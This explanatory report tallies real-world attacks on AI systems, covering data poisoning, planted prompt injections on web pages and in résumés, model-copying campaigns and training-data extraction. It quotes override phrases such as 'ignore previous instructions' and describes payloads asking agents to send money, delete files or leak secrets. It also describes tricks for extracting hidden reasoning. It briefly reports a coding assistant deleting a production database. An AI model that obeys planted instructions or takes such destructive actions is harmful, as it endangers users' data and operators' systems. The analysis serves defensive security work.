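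A more critical prompt made agents less likely to retrieve the altered dataset but no better at noticing that something was wrong with it. They did better when told to check each dataset's origin, look for statistical oddities and compare the dataset with similar data. With those checks, no run ended in false findings without a caveat.

The experiment is a demonstration of an attack the researchers describe as "so far unobserved", so it doesn't add to the count of real cases. They kept the altered datasets in private repositories to avoid spreading false data, and told the agents to start with a search tool that made those repositories look public. A real attacker's dataset might be harder to find, although the researchers think the tool made little difference. They used another AI model to score the runs, after checking its scores against a person's on a tenth of them.

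The altered files contained false information but no instructions to the agents, so the attack wasn't prompt injection. Gyevnár and colleagues call it "indirect data poisoning" and say it doesn't change the model's training data.

### Two ways to classify the same attack

Some researchers classify an attack by when the harmful content reaches the model, and reserve "data poisoning" for content that reaches it during training. Their best reason is that the remedies differ. The insurer can simply delete a false page from its document store, but it may have to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

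Others classify it by what the attacker corrupts. If the attacker has corrupted information that a model relies on, they call it poisoning whether the information is a training set, a web page or a saved memory. Demos, a British think tank, uses "RAG poisoning" for planting falsehoods on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will find them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with the help of retrieved documents.)

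There are good reasons for the second approach. Whoever runs the Pravda sites does the same thing whether a chatbot finds an article through search or a developer trains on it, so it seems odd for the attack's name to depend on a choice somebody else makes later. An outsider often can't tell which of the two happened, as the Gemini responses show. Some defences also overlap, since checking where data came from helps both before training and when a chatbot answers a question.

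But the second approach makes it impossible to compare how common poisoning and indirect prompt injection are. Every indirect injection puts hostile instructions in something the model reads, so it would also count as poisoning. Poisoning would then be at least as common as indirect injection by definition. Classifying attacks by when the harm enters works better for a ranking, even though it is sometimes hard to apply.

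The table sorts five cases both ways and gives each case one label. The cases include the nonsense page from the crawler trap Nepenthes and the planted text that Qwen 2.5-Max retrieved through search. "Neither" means a planted falsehood that entered a model's input after training.

| Case | By when the harm enters | By what the attacker corrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes page in FineWeb | Poisoning | Poisoning |
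| Planted text that Qwen 2.5-Max found | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
| Pravda articles that chatbots retrieved | Neither | Poisoning |
| Planted scientific datasets | Neither | Poisoning |
| Total | 1 poisoning, 2 prompt injection, 2 neither | 5 poisoning |

Prompt injection leads two to one in the first column, and poisoning leads five to zero in the second. Counting planted falsehoods as indirect prompt injection, as NIST does, makes the first column four to one. Allowing two labels per case makes the second five to two. Excluding the scientific datasets, which were a demonstration, doesn't change the leader in either column. But if a developer confirmed that it had trained a model on Pravda articles, that case would also count as poisoning in the first column, and the two attacks would tie there.

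These five cases aren't a sample, so neither column shows which attack is more common. But they show that the counting rule can affect the result more than the evidence does, especially when one entry stands for many events. If each of Microsoft's 50 prompts counts as a separate attempt, prompt injection leads by 51 to 1 in the first column and poisoning leads by 54 to 0 in the second.

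## How much prompt injection has been found in real use?

Researchers have found thousands of instructions to AI systems planted on public web pages, and hidden text in about 1 percent of one large collection of résumés. These are counts of attempts, and the researchers usually couldn't tell whether any AI system had obeyed. Many of the instructions on web pages are jokes or requests to be left alone.

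The most useful counts come from researchers who also report how many pages or documents they searched. These counts all concern indirect injection. Anyone can search the public web, but the commands people type into chatbots stay in companies' private logs, so direct injection could be far more common without outsiders knowing.

### A search of 1.2 billion web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched roughly half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, which came to 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). They looked for 3,963 phrases, which they compiled by collecting phrases from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapping in synonyms.

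A matching phrase alone is weak evidence of an injection, because security blogs quote the same phrases in warnings. The researchers therefore grouped similar matches and reviewed them partly by hand to check whether the text addressed an AI system or only discussed such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches (43 percent) as injections.

The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). The page count can overstate how many people are doing this, since a site owner can add one line to a server's settings and have it appear on every page. One template asking for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The host count can understate the number of people, because hundreds of advertisers may each have planted their own text on the same job board.

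The paper's abstract gives a larger total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The extra ones come from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, which the researchers queried for the suspicious phrases. Nobody knows how many pages those queries covered, so the larger total can't be divided by 1.2 billion to get a rate. The error would be largest for hosts, whose combined total of 2,042 is about seven times the number from Common Crawl.

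Even so, the true rate is probably higher than one page in 124,000. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in images, behind a login or in unfamiliar wording. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to particular AI systems.

In 81 percent of the Common Crawl cases, the site's operator had planted the injection. Another 18 percent were in material supplied by other people, such as job adverts, and fewer than 2 percent were in comments and similar posts. If the home insurer's chatbot reads an injection on a roofing firm's website, the roofing firm probably put it there.

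The researchers also looked up older copies of these pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with a saved copy, 93 percent already contained an injection three months earlier, 77 percent six months earlier and 66 percent a year earlier. Much of this text stays up for a long time, but these figures overstate how long the typical injection lasts, because a single snapshot is far more likely to include an injection that stays up for a year than one that lasts a day.

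### What the planted text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose. Many had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | What the text typically asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Random numbers, endless repetition or other nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | That an AI system not copy the content or train on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
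| Detecting bots | A code word or other sign that gives an AI system away | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Some new task with no obvious aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion | Praise, a citation or a good review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | The system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Some of these may not be attacks. Prompt injection, as defined earlier, requires an attacker, and someone who adds "do not train on this content" to her own biography is hardly an attacker. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but its targets include programs that copy web pages in bulk, and some site owners probably use nonsense to drive them away.

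About 1 percent of the injections look criminal. Thirteen asked for secrets, and another 157 contained commands, such as to delete files or a database. Khodayari and colleagues think these injections are mainly aimed at customer-support agents, which may have access to customers' data. The insurer's chatbot is that kind of system, so these injections matter more to the insurer than the thousands of requests for random numbers.

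### How often models obeyed

A planted instruction has no effect unless a model reads it. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. A chatbot that receives only the page's text would presumably never read those injections.

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections to test whether models would follow them. For each injection, they asked 13 models to summarize a page containing it, with the page supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent.

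Small models that received plain text followed the hidden instructions most often, 8 percent of the time. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that marks a sentence as hidden, so the instruction looks like any other line. Models followed the instructions less often when they received the page's code or the server's full response, partly because the input was too long for some of them. About a fifth of the runs with page code and a quarter of those with full responses ended in an error. In six runs across the experiment, a model pointed out the hidden instruction but still followed it.

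As a rough estimate from these rates, if the insurer's chatbot read 10,000 randomly chosen web pages a day, it would read one containing an injection about every 12 days. If it followed 1.6 percent of injections, it would follow one roughly every two years, and the most likely result would be some nonsense in an answer. At 8 percent, it would follow one about every five months.

A real chatbot doesn't read pages at random, though. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so a chatbot that kept to well-known sources would meet fewer. A fraudster targeting this insurer would plant text where he expected its chatbot to look, so the average rate for the web wouldn't matter. The experiment also covered only summaries. Khodayari and colleagues warn that models doing other tasks might be easier or harder to mislead, and an agent that can send money could do serious damage by following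 a single injected instruction.

### Google's scan

Google's threat intelligence teams searched several versions of the same archive, which has monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. They looked for popular phrases, then used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand.

The prompt injections Google found included pranks, attempts at promotion, and guidance meant to improve AI summaries for readers. Some sites tried to keep AI systems away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete files. Google considered these crude and thought most came from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking.

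The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It is also unclear whether Google adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If the snapshots grew from 2 billion pages to 3 billion, the number of malicious cases would grow by half even if the rate per page stayed the same.

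Both teams found mostly crude injections, but they aren't independent witnesses, because they searched the same archive for similar phrases.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a clearer reason to plant text than most website owners do. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. This paper is separate from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, whose first two authors have the same surnames.

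A program searched résumés for text that a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background. A language model then judged whether each piece of hidden text was an attempt to manipulate screening. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent.

The paper describes these as hidden prompt injections, but more than 90 percent of them contained no instructions. Most held extra keywords, such as lists of software tools or requirements copied from a job advert. Only about 140 résumés, or 0.07 percent of all those examined, contained instructions for an AI system, for example to recommend the applicant.

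A hidden list of skills is a claim rather than a command, so it is closer to the planted falsehoods in the previous section, though it may be true. It also may not be aimed at a language model. In hireEZ's older dataset, the program flagged 0.6 to 0.8 percent of résumés from 2019 to 2023. The researchers think applicants were already trying to fool keyword searches before screening with language models became common.

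The share in that dataset rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 but fell to 0.67 percent by the second half of 2025, back within its old range. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more cautious. Commands may still be increasing, since they made up 9.5 percent of the flagged résumés in a newer dataset, compared with 4.3 percent in the older one.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1 percent figure a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. After checking by hand, they estimated that about 14 percent of the program's flags were false alarms. They also read 100 résumés that both this program and a second one had passed, and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, both programs could still have missed something in as many as 3 percent of the résumés they passed, three times as many as the first program flagged.

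The study didn't test whether the hidden text helped applicants get interviews. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which planted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking if the candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many candidates used it.

Instructions to AI systems were almost 90 times as common in these résumés as on the web pages in Common Crawl. The ratio is very rough because the two teams used different methods. But one would expect a large difference, because applicants know that software may read their résumés, and they want a particular decision from it. Someone who sends an insurer a PDF with a claim is in much the same position, so the insurer should probably worry more about attachments than it would from the web figures alone.

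### Are organised attackers behind it?

Security companies have published more alarming examples. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live websites that the company found. One had instructions for AI agents to send 5,000 dollars through PayPal. Others were written to obtain a secret key, get files deleted or steer donations to a payment link. He doesn't report how many sites Forcepoint searched, so nobody can calculate what share of them contained such attacks.

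Some of the ten look like jokes, though Sewani treats them all as the work of attackers. One site has instructions for AI systems to write a poem about corn, and another has instructions to repeat the word "cows". On a third, the text is labelled "AI funnies", though he suspects the label is there to mislead anyone who inspects the page. The site with a request for a secret key also has an instruction not to reveal "the flag". Hacking competitions use that word for the answer to a puzzle, so the page may be part of a game.

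*Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has a clearer example of criminal intent. The team found a scam advert for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. The team says that, to its knowledge, this is the first reported attack of its kind, and that it knows of no confirmed case in which one worked against an ad-checking system in use. The report also includes the site that asks for 5,000 dollars, so adding the two companies' lists together would count it twice.

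Sewani found shared wording across several sites and thinks it suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95 percent of their injections, but they say their data doesn't show coordination. Website owners could have copied the same line from a blog post or installed the same add-on. Repetition can also come from a single site. Sewani describes a hidden line that sends users to another address as one of the most widely deployed techniques, but Khodayari and colleagues found a very similar template 1,262 times, all on one host.

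According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. This is fairly good evidence that such campaigns don't account for most of the crude injection text on the public web, but much weaker evidence that they don't exist, because both teams searched for well-known phrases. A skilled attacker would avoid those phrases and might email the text to one company, where no web scan would find it.

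### Attempts, vulnerabilities and victims

Planted text can harm someone only if an AI system reads it, obeys it and is able to do something harmful as a result. The web and résumé studies count the text, but only Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obeyed it. Neither they nor Sewani name a person or company that lost anything because of the text they found.

The effects of prompt injection in academic papers are also hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who used it in 2025 to manipulate peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. They describe the known real-world cases of prompt injection, including this one, as largely anecdotal. Unit 42 puts manipulated reviews among the low-impact or anecdotal cases. Hidden text in a paper is good evidence that an author tried to influence a review. To show that it worked, someone would need to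 know that the reviewer had used AI, and then compare the review with one of the same paper without the hidden text.

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in an AI system that companies were already using, but it is unclear whether anyone has exploited it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), cited by Khodayari and colleagues, call it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in such a system, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. But "real-world" may describe the product rather than the attack, in which case EchoLeak is a serious vulnerability and not an incident.

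### Does prompt injection cause most failures of AI agents?

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises the 2026 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. The article gives no count of failures to support the "most" in its headline. The closest figure is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks to AI agents.

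That is a count of categories, which can differ greatly in size. Prompt injection would still be linked to six of the ten even if the other four accounted for 90% of incidents. The link also shows only that prompt injection could lead to that type of failure, not that it did in any particular case.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's previous edition catalogued plausible threats, while the new one draws on published software flaws, suppliers' security advisories and reports of breaches. Only the breach reports necessarily describe harm to someone. The other two usually concern vulnerabilities, and the number found depends partly on how hard people look. n8n, a tool for automating work, has the most advisories, with 57. That may mean it is unusually insecure, or that it has many users and a team that reports problems promptly.

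Several of the most concrete incidents in the article don't appear to be prompt injection. In March 2026 an automated attacker stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a software package that connects applications to language models, and released two versions containing malicious code. The package had nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours before its removal. The publisher of another package, postmark-mcp, released 15 harmless versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. Both were attacks on the software supply chain. In a third case, in 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

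OWASP's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why agents are vulnerable. A model can't reliably separate commands from other text, so an attacker who gets text in front of an agent may be able to use the agent's powers. The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The insurer's chatbot would have all three if it could look up policies, open attachments and send emails. Meta has proposed a rule that would allow it only two of the three unless a person approved its actions.

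This is good advice for the insurer even if nobody has attacked it yet, but the advice can't show that prompt injection causes most failures of AI agents. To show that, researchers would have to collect incidents, work out what caused each one, and count how many began with text that an attacker had typed or planted.

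## How often are models copied or made to reveal data?

In 2026 Anthropic and Google disclosed eleven campaigns to copy their models, involving more than 200 million queries in total. There is far less public evidence of attackers querying a model until it outputs private data. Extraction can look rare or extremely common, depending mainly on whether one counts campaigns or queries.

### How one company copies another's model

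A company that wants to copy a model first needs access to it. If the provider would refuse, the company can use a proxy service, a reseller that runs thousands of accounts under false names. The company can then begin distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. A program sends the original huge numbers of questions, saves the answers and discards the bad ones before training. Training makes the new model more likely to give the same answers as the original, even to questions that nobody asked the original.

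The most valuable output to copy is usually the model's reasoning, which it writes before its final answer. Providers often show users only a summary of this reasoning, partly to make copying harder. Copiers therefore try to get the full reasoning, or have the original model grade the new model's answers, which is another way to transfer its abilities.

### What the providers disclosed

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, describes a campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini model, apparently to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

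Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (each a request and a reply) with its model, Claude. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs and reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

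| Disclosed | Who was accused | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, by Google | Nobody named | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Not given |
| February, by Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Part of the 24,000 |
| February, by Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given | Hundreds |
| February, by Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Part of the 24,000 |
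| September, by Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| September, by Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September, by Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| September, by Anthropic | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
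| September, by Anthropic | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
| September, by Anthropic | MiniMax and SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure covers some of the same weeks, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

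The two figures are also hard to reconcile. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that figure was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach 151 million. Either the campaign's daily rate more than tripled, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. If Anthropic undercounted at first, the other totals may be too low as well.

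OpenAI made its accusation in a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI review pointed to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, who had tried to hide the source of their requests by using other companies' routing services. The memo suggests that OpenAI's attempts to block copying have not stopped it.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to run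 a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

### Copying or heavy use?

Copying a model differs from ordinary use in what the customer does with the answers. A provider can't see that, though it can see who pays for an account, when requests arrive and what they contain.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several suspicious patterns from a US government advisory, including round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once, and groups of accounts with synchronized activity. But if the home insurer tested its chatbot every night with 50,000 reworded questions about storm damage, its traffic would be continuous, repetitive and narrow even though it wasn't copying anything.

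Copiers can also make each account look normal. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter come to about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily send. The provider has to link the accounts before it sees anything odd. Anthropic linked accounts using internet addresses, shared payment methods and other details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked one group of accounts to MiniMax partly by comparing the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that group's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

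This is quite good evidence of who was sending the requests, and the sudden switch looks more like copying than ordinary customer use. The evidence for the exact totals is weaker. Anthropic describes one proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. If a provider attributed all of such a network's traffic to one lab, it would also count people who wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it.

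Moonshot's case has a similar problem. Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The rest broke Anthropic's rules but may not have helped Moonshot copy Claude.

Providers also have different rules about who can use their models. Anthropic bars Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from using Claude. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). A request from Alibaba's Singapore office could therefore violate Anthropic's rules even if OpenAI or Google would allow it.

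### Who has checked these numbers?

The companies that published these figures have a lot to gain from them. Anthropic wants the US to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for these restrictions. In a June letter, it asked Congress to penalise the labs responsible and make it easier for US developers to share information. Copying also produces cheaper competitors. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero".

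As with the survey sponsors, these interests could affect which cases a company publicises and which number it puts first. Accusations can also become broader as others repeat them. Mahmood told a House committee in written testimony that all the major US AI companies, including Google, have accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks, and cited Google's February report. But Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the extraction it found to researchers and private companies around the world.

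The main official support is a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names six companies, which the agencies say took billions of tokens through "millions of exchanges". Five of them also appear in Anthropic's reports. The sixth, StepFun, does not, which suggests that the agencies also had other sources.

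The US government is competing with China over AI, though, so the advisory is not a neutral audit. At least one passage also seems inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the dates may be wrong.

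In November 2026, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that training on American models' answers had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Because this evidence comes from neither the US labs nor the US government, it makes the providers' general claim much more believable, but it doesn't confirm the number of exchanges or the fake accounts. According to the article, distillation is not illegal, and Chinese officials defended it to their US counterparts as a standard technique.

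The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* relies on unnamed sources, who say Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder. If so, fewer attacks on one provider may only mean that the attackers moved to another.

### Getting data out of a model

A model memorises only some of its training data, and its output mixes memorised text with invented text. An attacker who wants the training data therefore has to get the model to produce a lot of output and then work out which parts are genuine.

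Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes printed memorised text, including people's contact details. They spent about 200 dollars on queries and confirmed more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages by comparing the output with a large collection of web pages. This was a demonstration, and the researchers told OpenAI about the weakness before they published.

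Hidden instructions are easier to recover, since asking for them often works. The attacker can ask several times in different words to see whether the replies agree. The loss is small for most companies. For example, a policyholder who reads the insurer's system prompt will learn that the chatbot should discuss only home insurance.

In the largest recent case of extracting hidden text outside research, Anthropic says a lab sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for getting it to reveal its full reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. One copier asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

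Moonshot and DeepSeek used a more technical method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's replies carried a coded reference to that reasoning so that the software could look it up later in the conversation. The labs saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. They did this to copy Claude's abilities, so these cases belong to both kinds of extraction.

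Theft of personal data by querying a model is much harder to document. About 19 of the companies in IBM's 2025 survey reported model inversion, a form of this theft, but their answers don't show what the attackers obtained. The companies may not know either, since a successful query can look like an ordinary question.

### Leaks that nobody extracted

Many leaks involving AI systems are not extraction. If an insurer's employee pastes a claims file into a public chatbot, the employee has disclosed the data. If the insurer connects its own chatbot to the wrong folder and a customer asking about her policy sees a neighbour's, the cause is a bad setting. This becomes extraction when someone notices the mistake and uses it to collect more policies.

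Anthropic's September report includes several cases that are easy to misclassify. An engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned company gave Moonshot's Kimi internal code and working passwords from several firms. Moonshot passed the requests to Claude without telling him, so Anthropic received them. DeepSeek did the same with requests that exposed the login details for a Russian government database. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude, which contained names, contact information and company data from hundreds of people.

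In these cases, the users' own supplier sent their data to a company they had never dealt with. Nobody had to query a model to get it. The data was exposed because labs were trying to copy Claude, so an analyst could reasonably classify the cases as extraction, privacy violation or both. OWASP's category of "sensitive information disclosure" is broad enough to include both attacks and accidents.

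### Campaigns, accounts or queries

The disclosures in the first table total over 206 million exchanges and eleven campaigns, counting each accused lab in a report as one campaign. The next table compares extraction with two counts given earlier: the 12,075 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in half of a Common Crawl archive, and the 15 pages from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes that Zhang and colleagues found in public web data. Only the unit used to count extraction changes from row to row.

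| Unit for extraction | Extraction | Planted instructions | Poisoned pages | Extraction's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 11 | 12,075 | 15 | Last |
| Accounts (Anthropic's February report alone) | About 24,000 | 12,075 | 15 | First |
| Queries | Over 206 million | 12,075 | 15 | First |

The first row understates extraction because it compares whole campaigns with single pieces of text. This mistake is easy to make because providers tend to report campaigns, while people who scan the web tend to report pages. When all three attacks are grouped roughly by who was responsible, extraction comes second with eight parties (seven Chinese labs and whoever attacked Gemini), behind planted instructions with 285 websites and ahead of poisoning with two projects.

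The last row is misleading in the other direction because it counts queries. Copying a model takes a huge number of them, whereas a fraudster may need only one hidden sentence in a PDF for a prompt injection. To count prompt injection the same way, researchers would need to know how many times AI systems had read each planted instruction and how many commands people had typed into chatbots. Those numbers are in private logs and could also run to many millions.

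The number of queries is also a poor guide to how many organisations were attacked. The US agencies name models from four developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that a competitor could also copy a smaller company's custom model, such as one tuned for financial analysis. But most businesses with a chatbot rent a model and have no special capabilities of their own that a competitor could copy. The share of companies whose models somebody has tried to copy may be close to 100 percent among developers of leading US models, but it is probably close to zero among all companies with a chatbot.

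## What do incident databases show when attacks are counted together?

Incident databases don't show that either data poisoning or prompt injection is clearly the most common attack. The largest count, which OWASP made for the 2026 edition of its list of risks, would have left prompt injection outside the top ten. Researchers who labelled a smaller set of software flaws by hand counted 18 cases of prompt injection and 7 of data and model poisoning.

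These counts use one unit, the database record, for every attack, which is better than comparing campaigns with web pages. But a record may describe a flaw that nobody has exploited, a chatbot error that no attacker caused, or the results of a whole survey.

### How OWASP built its 2026 ranking

OWASP based earlier editions of its list on security practitioners' judgement. The 2026 edition, published in August, also used records of what had gone wrong. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the method in an article that quotes Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 records had enough detail to sort into categories.

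The other 1,075 records, or 14 percent, were too vague to use. Leaving them out could undercount poisoning, since a company that suspects tampering with its training data often can't say what the attacker changed.

OWASP then combined two sources:

ranking score = 0.75 × practitioners' vote + 0.25 × incident data

The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they worried that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The list is therefore mainly a ranking of practitioners' concerns, adjusted for what the records contain.

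*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, another security company, lists the ten entries and describes where the vote and the data disagreed. In the table, "not given" means the published accounts don't compare the vote and the data for that entry.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Incident data compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Much lower, outside the top ten |
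| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | In agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | In agreement |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Not given |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Not given |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Not given |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Much higher, near the top |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Not given |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not given |
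| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Not given |

Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth because excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more permissions or freedom than it needs, moved above it. Poisoning still ranks directly behind supply chain, as it did in 2025, so the fall isn't evidence that poisoning has become rarer.

### Where did poisoning rank in the incident data?

The most useful figure here would be the number of records OWASP's classifiers assigned to data and model poisoning. The accounts by ReversingLabs, Invicti, Infosecurity Magazine and Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, include neither this number nor poisoning's rank based on incident data alone.

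Nobody can work out that place from the final ranking. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two places using its weights. Poisoning would score 5 if it came fifth in both the vote and the data, fourth in the vote and eighth in the data, or sixth in the vote and second in the data.

OWASP probably used a finer score than this. With simple averaging, prompt injection would score 3.5 at best, with first place in the vote and eleventh in the data. Sensitive information disclosure would beat it with a score of 2 if it came second in both.

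Prompt injection fell outside OWASP's published top ten, so OWASP must have counted at least eleven categories. If it counted exactly eleven, all the others, including poisoning, ranked above prompt injection.

But OWASP may have counted more than eleven categories. Respan reports that OWASP folded several newer risks into existing entries instead of listing them separately. For example, it put attacks hidden in images or sound under prompt injection, and fine-tuning a model to remove its safety behaviour under poisoning. If the classifiers counted these risks separately, there could have been 13 or 14 categories, the totals for prompt injection and poisoning would both have been lower, and poisoning could have ranked below prompt injection.

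A category can rank low and still have many cases. If each record was assigned to only one category, and ten categories ranked above prompt injection, then prompt injection could have accounted for anywhere from none of the records to one in eleven, or about 600.

Even an exact count of poisoning would use a broad definition of the term. According to Respan, the 2026 entry covers data that a system retrieves or reuses, as well as tampering during a model's distribution.

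OWASP's list splits extraction across several categories. Copying a model falls under unbounded consumption, which also covers attacks that run up a company's computing bill. Recovering a system prompt falls under hidden context exposure, and leaks of personal data fall under sensitive information disclosure.

### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP thinks the incident data understates prompt injection. In its report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it writes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." According to Invicti, the project leaders call this a "defense effect".

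The idea is reasonable. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters send the insurer PDFs with hidden commands, but the insurer has stopped its chatbot from sending emails. The commands might fool the chatbot every time without exposing any customer's data, so the insurer would have no leak to report. Some evidence also suggests that simple injections usually fail, since the models Khodayari and colleagues tested followed planted instructions in only 1.6 percent of runs.

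However, the published accounts don't measure how much defences reduce the count. They mostly cite the low count as evidence, but that is what OWASP is trying to explain. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing companies with and without strong defences, or by counting the attempts each company blocked. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended companies should have many more successful injections.

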